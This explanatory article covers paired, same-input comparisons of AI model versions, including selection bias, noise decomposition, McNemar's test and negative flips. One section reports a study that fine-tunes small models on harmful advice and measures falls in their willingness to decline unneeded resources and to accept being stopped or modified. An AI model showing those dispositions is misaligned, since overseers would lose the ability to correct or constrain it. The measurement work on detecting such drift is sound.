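# Comparing model versions on the same inputs: what paired designs measure and what they miss

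## What does it mean to put the same input to two versions of a model?

A same-input comparison tests whether a new release of an AI model behaves differently from an older one. Evaluators give both releases the same inputs, score the two replies to each input, and take the difference between each pair of scores. Statisticians call this a paired design. It works for any behaviour that evaluators can score, including correctness, refusals and style. For example, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview and found that table use rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

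Comparing overall rates from different months can confuse a change in the model with a change in what users ask for. Suppose a company measures the percentage of replies that are harmful in October, switches to a new model, and measures it again in November. Some of the difference may come from November's users asking for different things. Wang (2025) makes the point with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. The ten-point gap is much better evidence if both models take the same exam. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

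Holding the inputs fixed limits coverage, because an evaluator can compare two versions only on inputs that both can still receive, and those may not be typical of what people ask. This skews the results to the extent that the model's behavior changed more, or less, on the excluded inputs than on the included ones.

### Versions, inputs and replies

A model version is one fixed release of a model, identified by a dated name or a known set of weights (the learned numbers that determine its replies). A product name is usually not specific enough, because the model behind it can change. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers sent unchanged prompts to several chatbots for 30 days. After day 14, the Mistral chatbot's comments on presidential actions abruptly nearly tripled in length, and its average score for those actions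 fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral did not state which model was behind the new system, and a user would have noticed little more than a renamed option in the interface.

Developers who use a model through its programming interface can specify the version more exactly, but they need to check what kind of name they are using. Some names are aliases, which the company can redirect to a different version. For example, gpt-5.6 sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Other names are snapshots, which let a developer lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. The presence or absence of a date in a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated release. Even a snapshot fixes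 only the model. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour, so two tests of one snapshot in different months may not be testing quite the same system.

The input is everything the model receives before it replies: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), any earlier turns of the conversation, the user's message, the available tools and the settings. Changing any of these changes the input, and the effect can differ by version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several AI models rate the same research papers as a peer reviewer would. When a single line replaced the long system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 would accept dropped to 57%, while none of Claude Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed.

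Settings are the easiest part of the input to overlook, because they can differ without anyone having changed them. Claude Opus 5.5 works at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A developer who sends both models the same text without setting the effort has sent two different inputs, and no error message will appear. A difference in settings can change an evaluation's conclusion. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as that share grew.

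A model can give different replies to an identical input. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it normally samples each one, drawing it at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it should take the most probable token every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, still gave 80 different replies when engineers asked it 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the number of requests a server handles at once changes the order in which it adds numbers, and so how it rounds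 them. After the engineers rewrote the software to remove that dependence, all 1,000 replies matched. Customers of a hosted model cannot make that repair themselves. Google Cloud lets them fix the seed of the random draw, but its *Content generation parameters* page promises only a best effort at repeating the reply, and developers using Claude Fable 5.2 must leave out the temperature setting altogether.

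A difference between one old reply and one new reply is very weak evidence that the versions behave differently, because two runs of an unchanged model can also differ. Kaplan measures how much they differ with a null test, which compares a version with itself. The true change is zero in that comparison, so any difference is treated as noise.

The last part of the comparison is the grader, which scores each reply. It can be a person, a program that looks for table formatting, or another AI model. Graders make mistakes, but these distort a comparison less than they distort a single measurement. Kaplan argues that if a grader is equally biased before and after an update, the bias cancels out in the difference between the scores, unless the grader can detect none of the change in behaviour.

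### The change on one input, and its average

Write Y_old(x) for the old version's score on input x and Y_new(x) for the new version's, each averaged over enough repeated replies for the randomness to wash out. If a harmful reply scores 1 and a harmless one 0, this average is simply the harmful-reply rate on that input. The change on the input is

d(x) = Y_new(x) − Y_old(x)

When each version gives one reply and the score is yes-or-no, the evaluator's estimate of d(x) is rough and can only be −1, 0 or +1. An input where the two scores differ is called a flip, and a flip from right to wrong is a negative flip.

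In its peer-review test, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* told both models that about 30% of submissions get accepted. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the papers and Claude Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. Nineteen verdicts changed from favourable to unfavourable, and none changed the other way. Over 24 papers the average of d is −19/24, a fall of 79 percentage points. Comparing only the two percentages would have given about the same figure, but would not have shown that every change was in the same direction.

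Two averages of d matter from here on. The first is over the common set, the inputs that evaluators can run on both versions and score for both. The second is over the target population, the inputs someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all user traffic in a given month. Evaluators report the first average, but readers usually want the second. Selection bias is the difference between the two.

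Let S equal 1 for an input in the common set and 0 for any other input in the target population. Then

selection bias = (average d over the common set) − (average d over the target population) = Cov(S, d) / Pr(S = 1)

Pr(S = 1) is the share of the target population that falls in the common set, and Cov(S, d) is the covariance, which measures whether S and d rise and fall together. To prove the formula, note that S·d is zero for every input outside the common set, so the average of d over the common set is E(S·d) / Pr(S = 1), where E is the average over the whole target population. Subtracting E(d) and putting both terms over Pr(S = 1), which equals E(S), gives the numerator E(S·d) − E(S)·E(d), which is the definition of Cov(S, d).

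Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives this identity for surveys, with "recorded or not" in place of S. The identity is algebraic and assumes nothing about how the data were collected. A recent review, *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), restates it for samples not drawn at random, which include most sets of inputs shared by both model versions.

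The average change on the common set is biased only if an input's membership in the set is related to the size of its change. The missing inputs can be harder or more dangerous without causing this bias. For example, if they started with a higher rate of harmful replies but improved by the same number of percentage points as the rest, the average change on the common set would still be right. (The percentage improvement would be off, since one point is a smaller fraction of a higher rate.) If an evaluator picks inputs at random from the target population and can re-ask all of them, membership and change are related only by chance.

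The common set of inputs has to be part of the target population. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, runs frozen, public sets of prompts on each new release for a few dollars per model or less. One set asks the model to pick a word. This is a cheap, repeatable way to detect that something has changed, but few users type such prompts, and no formula extends the result to the prompts they do type.

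### A thousand inputs

Suppose a company's target population is its 1,000 inputs from last month. It can rerun 800 of them on the new version. The other 200 involve files or tools, and nobody can give them to the new version in their original form. The company can see the new version's results only in the top row of the table. The bottom two rows show what an all-knowing observer would see.

| Inputs | Number | Harmful, old version | Harmful, new version | Change |
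|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-askable | 800 | 2% (16 replies) | 1% (8 replies) | −1 point |
| Files or tools | 200 | 3% (6 replies) | 6% (12 replies) | +3 points |
| All | 1,000 | 2.2% (22 replies) | 2.0% (20 replies) | −0.2 points |

The company would report that the new version halved the rate of harmful replies. Over all 1,000 inputs, the rate barely changed, falling from 2.2% to 2.0%, and on work with files and tools it doubled. The selection bias is −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8 points. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.8 × (−1) − 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.64, and dividing by 0.8 gives −0.8.

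*Role of survey response rates on valid inference*, a study of national HIV surveys in which some people decline the test, gives a quicker way to compute the bias, which is to multiply the share of people missing by the difference between them and the people observed. Here a fifth of the inputs are missing, and the change on those inputs differs from the change on the rest by four points, so the bias is again 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points in size. The company knows the share missing but hasn't measured the difference. Strictly, its 800 results show only that the new version's rate on all 1,000 inputs lies between 0.8% (if none of the missing replies is harmful) and 20.8% (if all of them are).

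More data of the same kind would not reduce the bias. With 800,000 inputs out of a million, it would still be 0.8 points, and the error bars around the wrong answer would be much narrower. Meng examined the same problem in polls before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between being recorded in the survey data and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400.

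### Why the overall rate can move the other way

So far the mix of inputs has stood still. In real use it moves, and the overall rate moves with it. Let p₁(x) be the share of use that input x makes up in the first month, when the old version is running, and p₂(x) its share in the second month, under the new version. The overall rate in each month is the sum of share times score, and the difference between the two months splits exactly in two:

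total change = Σ p₁(x) · d(x) + Σ [p₂(x) − p₁(x)] · Y_new(x)

The first sum is the within-input change, with the first month's inputs held fixed. The second is the composition change, which comes from people asking for different things. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955 to separate real differences between two populations' rates from differences in the populations' makeup. A same-input comparison removes the second sum by design and estimates the first, subject to selection bias.

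Now suppose files and tools grow from 20% to 40% of the company's use. The overall rate in the second month is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%, up 0.8 points from 2.2%. Within-input change lowers the rate by 0.2 points, and composition change raises it by 1.0. The company's paired test, which shows a halving, and its monthly dashboard, which shows a rise of more than a third, are both arithmetically correct.

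The −0.2 holds only for the first month's mix, so it isn't enough to conclude that the new version is slightly better and that the users are responsible for the increase. On the second month's mix, the old version would have produced harmful replies at a rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.4%, and the new one produces 3.0%. The within-input change is then +0.6 points instead of −0.2, and the composition change shrinks to +0.2. Which figure is right depends on whether the question is about the first month's users or the second month's, so evaluators need to choose a target population before they run the comparison.

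The split also assumes that the grader applied one standard throughout, which human graders may not do. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people voted "both are bad" more and more often on pairs of models that had not changed. The split also doesn't identify causes. If the new version is better with files, people will bring it more files, so part of the change in composition is an effect of the release. Replaying last month's inputs cannot detect that effect.

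## How does pairing separate real change from noise?

Some inputs are harder than others for almost any model. Comparing model versions on the same inputs removes that shared difficulty from the result, which eliminates much of the random error.

Write A for the new version's score on a randomly chosen input and B for the old version's, so that A − B is the change on that input. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. The distance of A − B from its mean is A's distance from its own mean minus B's. Squaring this gives A's squared distance, plus B's, minus twice the product of the two distances. Averaging over inputs then gives

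Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The standard error is how much chance typically moves the average difference over n inputs, and it equals the square root of Var(A − B)/n. An evaluator who has only the two overall percentages cannot compute the covariance between A and B, and has to treat the versions as if they had been tested on different inputs.

If the two versions have equal variances and their scores have correlation ρ, the formula becomes 2Var(A)(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. Pairing helps more when the models are similar, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs. Wang plotted many models' results question by question and found this overlap among models with similar overall accuracy. Pairing helps even more when one model is nearly a copy of the other. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler,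 Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after engineers compress them to run more cheaply. Typically, both versions get about half the questions right and their scores differ on about 10% of them. In that case, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced this analysis to language-model evaluations and supplied much of the method that later papers use. Miller calls the gain "free" because the evaluator already has the replies and only has to analyse them differently.

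### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts on both versions and scores each reply as good or bad.

| | New version good | New version bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version good | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version bad | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 prompts, 60 go from a bad reply to a good one and 40 go from good to bad, for a net gain of 20 good replies, or 2 points. The change is +1 on 60 prompts, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 900. The average squared change is 0.1, and subtracting the square of the mean change leaves a variance of 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.0 point. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from just above zero to just under 4 points.

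An evaluator with only the two percentages would add the separate variances, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, and get a standard error of 1.75 points. The interval would run from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the evaluator would have no clear evidence of a change. An unpaired comparison would need about 3,100 prompts per version to match the precision of the paired one.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of table in 1947. If the versions are equally good overall, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, McNemar's statistic is

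(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the result is just significant at the conventional 5% level. An exact version of the test treats the flips as 100 tosses of a fair coin, which would split 60–40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time. The result narrowly misses significance on that version. At this flip rate, two points is about the smallest change an evaluator can detect with 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator would miss a real change of that size about half the time.

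Evidence that a model got better or worse comes from the imbalance between flips in the two directions, not the total number of flips. If 160 prompts had flipped one way and 140 the other, the net change would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be only 1.33, which could easily arise by chance. Kübler and colleagues note that flips are common even when nobody has altered the model, because of the rounding differences described earlier. But the imbalance can reveal small changes. When the researchers compressed part of the working memory and computation of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, accuracy fell by only 0.79% across several benchmarks. The probability of getting such lopsided flips by chance was about 1 in 60,000.

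The 900 prompts on which the versions agree have no effect on McNemar's statistic. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, and they cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips. This is sensible if the evaluator only wants to know whether a model got worse, but it inflates the average change. In the example, the gain is 2 points over all 1,000 prompts but 20 points over the 100 that flipped.

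For rare behaviours, the same two failure rates can be strong or weak evidence of a real change, depending on how much the two versions' failures overlap. In the previous section's example, harmful replies fell from 16 to 8 on the 800 inputs that the company could rerun. If the new version's eight failures were all among the old version's 16, eight inputs flipped, all towards harmless. By the exact test, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the two versions had no failures in common, 16 inputs flipped towards harmless and eight towards harmful, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

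### Noise from questions and noise from replies

If the evaluator ran the same 1,000 prompts again, the result would differ a little because the replies are partly random. A fresh set of 1,000 prompts would add another source of variation. Wang splits the variance accordingly:

Var(A − B) = Var_x(E[A − B | x]) + E_x(Var[A − B | x])

Here E[A − B | x] is the true change on question x, averaged over all the replies the versions might give. Its variance across questions is the question noise. Var[A − B | x] is the variance that random replies cause on question x, and its average across questions is the reply noise.

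Pairing reduces question noise, because shared difficulty cancels. It cannot reduce reply noise, because the random parts of the two versions' replies are independent. Repeated sampling reduces reply noise to 1/K of its former size if each version answers each question K times. Wang illustrates the combined effect of pairing and repeated sampling with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

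| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one reply per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, replies averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one reply per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, replies averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Repeated sampling helps most when the noise from replies is larger than the noise from questions, and Wang found that it usually is. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from replies. It was about a sixth for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on software repairs. Averaging 36 replies per task in that comparison would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter of its single-reply value. Successive versions of one model may often resemble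 that pair more than two unrelated models.

Miller gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

n = 7.85 × (Q + R_new/K + R_old/K) / δ²

questions, where Q is the question variance of the change and R_new and R_old are the reply variances of the two versions. In one of Miller's examples, with no reply noise and moderately correlated versions, detecting 3 points takes 969 questions. In another, with only 198 questions, going from one reply to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

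Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove reply noise, because doing so can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure, which triples the question variance. Wang found a similar trade-off on a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from replies at temperature 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. The lower temperature had mainly replaced reply noise with question noise, which can't be removed by averaging over more replies.

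With enough repetition, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If one version is right 60% of the time on every question and the other 61%, enough replies will show that the one-point gap is not due to chance. Evaluators have to decide separately whether one point matters, and they should do so before they see the data.

These formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but inputs often come in groups. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a log of user traffic may contain many messages from one conversation. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors. To compute one, you add up each group's deviations from the overall average change, square each group's total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by n. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for a single model's score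 was three times the ordinary one. If the 1,000 prompts in the worked example were really 200 questions in five wordings each, and the five always flipped together, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 1.0, and a 2-point gain would no longer be good evidence of a real change.

### Testing the test

A formula can understate the noise if its assumptions fail, so it helps to check the whole procedure on cases with a known answer. Kaplan's October 2026 instrument does this for changes in a model's tendencies. It adapts a method from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which found no detectable loss of quality when a model ran at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision. That method could detect differences as small as 0.3 points on its rating scale.

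The October study tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Thirty questions test self-interest, or whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six paraphrases. The study also includes 35 plainly harmful requests, which have no paraphrases. A separate AI model classifies each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan computes intervals by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random and keeping each one's paraphrases together, so that six versions of one question are not counted as six independent pieces of evidence. The correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three.

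For the null test, each of 40 combinations of model, training and settings answered every question twice. If the 95% intervals are right, about two of the 40 comparisons on each topic should show a "change" by chance. Two did on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. The two runs still typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions, so an evaluator without a null test could easily mistake a 3-point difference between two releases on those questions for a real change.

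A null test can show that false alarms are rare, but an instrument that never detected anything would also pass. So Kaplan also created changes of known strength, using the harmful medical advice described earlier. Every dose used the same 6,000 questions and amount of training, and only the share of harmful answers varied. The comparison model was trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training has side effects. Such training lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. Against that baseline, Llama's rate of aligned answers on self-interest fell by 19 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful, 27 points at 90% and 31 points at 100%. Qwen's rate, with step-by-step reasoning on, fell by 12 points at 100%, with an interval of 8 to 17.

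The instrument's resolution is the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The ranges below are in percentage points and cover comparisons in which little or nothing changed.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
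| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Qwen does best on self-interest with reasoning on because about 95% of its answers are aligned, which leaves little room for random variation but also little room to detect an improvement. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. Differences in rare behaviours take even more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate of misaligned replies from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

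When a comparison finds no detectable change, Kaplan reports a bound on how large a change it could have missed, based on the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Neither Qwen with reasoning on at the 75% dose nor Llama after training on correct advice showed a detectable shift in self-interest. The bound was 2.9 points for Qwen and 8.6 points for Llama, so only the Qwen result rules out a shift of 5 points.

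Kaplan's breakdown of the noise also extends Wang's finding beyond tests with right and wrong answers, the only kind Wang used. For single replies in the self-interest comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability, and differences between questions accounted for at most 25%. But those differences persist across all the paraphrases of a question, so they matter more once the evaluator has averaged many replies. Adding new questions then helps more than rewording old ones.

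### What ordinary error bars leave out

The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons. That figure comes from scoring the same replies twice with the same classifier, so it excludes disagreement between graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured that disagreement with three AI judges on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular items accounted for another 17%. Across Messing's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small.

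A larger sample makes this problem worse. More inputs narrow the interval but don't reduce the uncertainty from using only one judge and one prompt wording. Messing used three AI judges and five prompt wordings to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies, and then simulated samples of different sizes. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

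Pairing removes the part of this error that is the same for both versions. If a judge favours one version's style, or the software around the models suits one version better, that advantage ends up in the measured change. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives AI agents 89 command-line tasks, and its published intervals reflect only repeated runs of those tasks. Those intervals separated four pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and the tendency of some models to do better with particular agent software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 neighbouring pairs. An evaluator who compares two releases with one judge and one agent setup has measured the change under those conditions, and needs at least a small trial with other judges and setups to know how far it generalises.

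Small samples cause a different failure, because the usual interval assumes that the average of the scores follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only with enough scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true values and found that nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the truth 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. In paired comparisons on small samples, the intervals from every non-Bayesian method they tried contained the truth much less often than they should have. For example, if two versions agree on all 20 prompts, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a true flip rate of 14% would produce that result about one time in 20. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a broad range of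 possible success rates and narrows it as results come in.

All of these corrections concern the kinds of input that the evaluator sampled, and a narrow error bar on the common set is no evidence about inputs outside it. Survey researchers call this problem coverage error. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, whose estimates would be precise but incomplete. In Kaplan's preliminary run, training on harmful advice lowered the rate of aligned answers by 2.6 points across seven kinds of behaviour combined, which was within the noise, but by about 18 points on self-interest alone. If the run had left out the self-interest questions, any number of extra questions about the other six behaviours would have narrowed the interval without revealing that fall.

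## What have same-input comparisons found?

Same-input comparisons have often found large differences between versions of a model, including versions that a company served under the same name. Usually the newer version does better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average change can be small even when behaviour has changed a lot. The average also depends heavily on which inputs the evaluator chose.

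### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known example, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version usually worked through the divisions, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version did not follow the instruction and gave only an answer, in about four characters. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from the June version not reasoning when asked to.

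The size of the fall also depends on which numbers are tested. Half of these were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite (not prime), so it was right about 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes. The test in the paper's first draft used only primes, and accuracy on it fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Critics said that on such a test, a model that has only changed its default answer appears to have lost an ability.

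If the March version also got 97.6% of the primes right in the revised test, it must have got 352 of the 500 composites right. You can then work out how the two versions would have compared on other mixes of primes and composites.

| Numbers in the test | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 |
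| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% prime) | 73% | 89% | +16 |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29 |

The June version would have looked better on random numbers, even though it had stopped checking whether each number was prime. Most numbers in that range are composite, so always answering "composite" is right 89% of the time.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. In the coding test, a reply counted as correct only if it ran exactly as written and passed the tests, so correct code failed if the model put stray formatting around it. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more formatting mistakes in June than in March. These mistakes are a real problem for a developer whose software runs the reply directly, but they barely matter to someone copying code out of a chat window.

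Chen and colleagues chose simple tasks to show that large changes can happen, and did not claim to measure ChatGPT's behaviour as a whole. They cite ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly small shifts of less than 5%.

### Negative flips

Engineers who replace one model with another care about new mistakes as well as average accuracy, because a new mistake can break something that used to work. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2%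 of images without changing the accuracy.

A much better model still produces negative flips. Replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate model gave a negative flip rate of about 3%. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model got right. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

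Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the idea to language models. They fine-tuned successive base models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, for the same tasks and found negative flips in every case. To reduce them, they trained a small add-on to the new model, pulling its predictions towards the new model's wherever the new model already predicted the right token, and towards the old model's elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%. They also argue for counting cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

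Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that could predict which inputs would regress. They studied six pairs of open models on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The candidate signals included each model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the two versions' predictions differed. Sheng and Lu calculate the negative flip rate over only the inputs that the old model got right. In the last section's worked example, 40 of 1,000 prompts went from good to bad, and the old version had 800 good replies, so the rate is 4% by Yan's definition and 5% by Sheng and Lu's.

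No signal worked on every task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures that compared the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. When the comparison was limited to questions the old model had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, a randomly chosen negative flip ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip 82% to 85% of the time (chance is 50%). Without the answer key to identify those questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight brought a clear net gain, 1.8 points on a set of 164 coding problems.

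When only the old version can receive an input, its confidence is the only one of these signals available. That confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but was close to chance on one of the two coding benchmarks, which makes it hard to guess what happened on such inputs.

### Small gains that hide large movements

A single reply can flip by chance, so a count of flips mixes real changes with noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate the two for each question using the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each question as a patient and repeated replies to it as the measurements.

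The test used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Two pairs of small open models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. For each question, the index is

RCI = (new success rate − old success rate) / S

where S is the typical size of a difference caused by measurement error alone. Cacioli estimated it from how closely two random halves of the ten replies agreed. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

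| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The net gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were therefore much smaller than the changes in either direction. The paper gives a second, higher set of counts for Llama, with 321 questions better and 270 worse, which would be 16% and 14%.

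More than half the questions could not show a change, because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong. Cacioli removed these for part of the analysis, leaving 952 questions for Llama and 652 for Qwen. Of the remaining Qwen questions, 86% had reliably changed, compared with 28% of the full set. The 86% applies only to questions that could show a change, so it would be misleading as a description of the whole test.

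The index counts differences as reliable too easily on questions of medium difficulty. It uses one value of S for every question in a pair, and the many questions with no variation keep that value small. As a result, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. But if a version gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten replies from that same version will differ by at least two correct answers about 50% of the time.

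Cacioli also compared the results with 1,000 random shuffles of the version labels. For Qwen, the 306 improvements just exceeded the shuffles' 95th percentile of 299, and the 254 deteriorations did not. But tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of the 560 changes would also give a 95th percentile of 299. The shuffles therefore seem to test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the changes are larger than noise.

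The size of the changes is better evidence that many of them are real. Among the reliably changed questions, the median shift was five correct answers out of ten for Llama and nine for Qwen. At least 213 Llama questions shifted by five or more. Even if the success rate had stayed at 50% on all 952 questions, only about 40 would have shifted that far by chance.

Of the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly in at most two of ten replies, 163 improved with Llama 3.1 and none got worse. Of those it answered correctly in at least eight, 105 got worse and none improved. This pattern is partly regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to look less extreme when measured again. Excluding questions whose results did not change also contributes to the pattern. A question that Llama 3 always failed stays in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 sometimes gets it right, so it can only count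 as an improvement.

Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse only at law. Regression to the mean would not explain why the two models got worse at different subjects. A law firm and a physics department could therefore reasonably disagree about which update was an improvement.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with the usual method of scoring one reply at temperature 0, which missed 42% of the questions that the index classed as changed. A question whose success rate rises from 10% to 40%, for example, may still get the same wrong answer at temperature 0. Of the 329 questions that flipped at temperature 0, the index classed 25% as unchanged. Sheng and Lu's study also used single replies, so some of the flips they tried to predict may have been small shifts between nearly tied answers rather than real losses of ability.

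Both studies include these two model pairs, but their results differ on which update brought the larger gain. Sheng and Lu report average gains of 6 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen across multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. On Cacioli's four subjects, Qwen gained more than Llama. The studies also used different settings, but the choice of inputs alone could easily reverse the order.

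### Behaviour without a right answer

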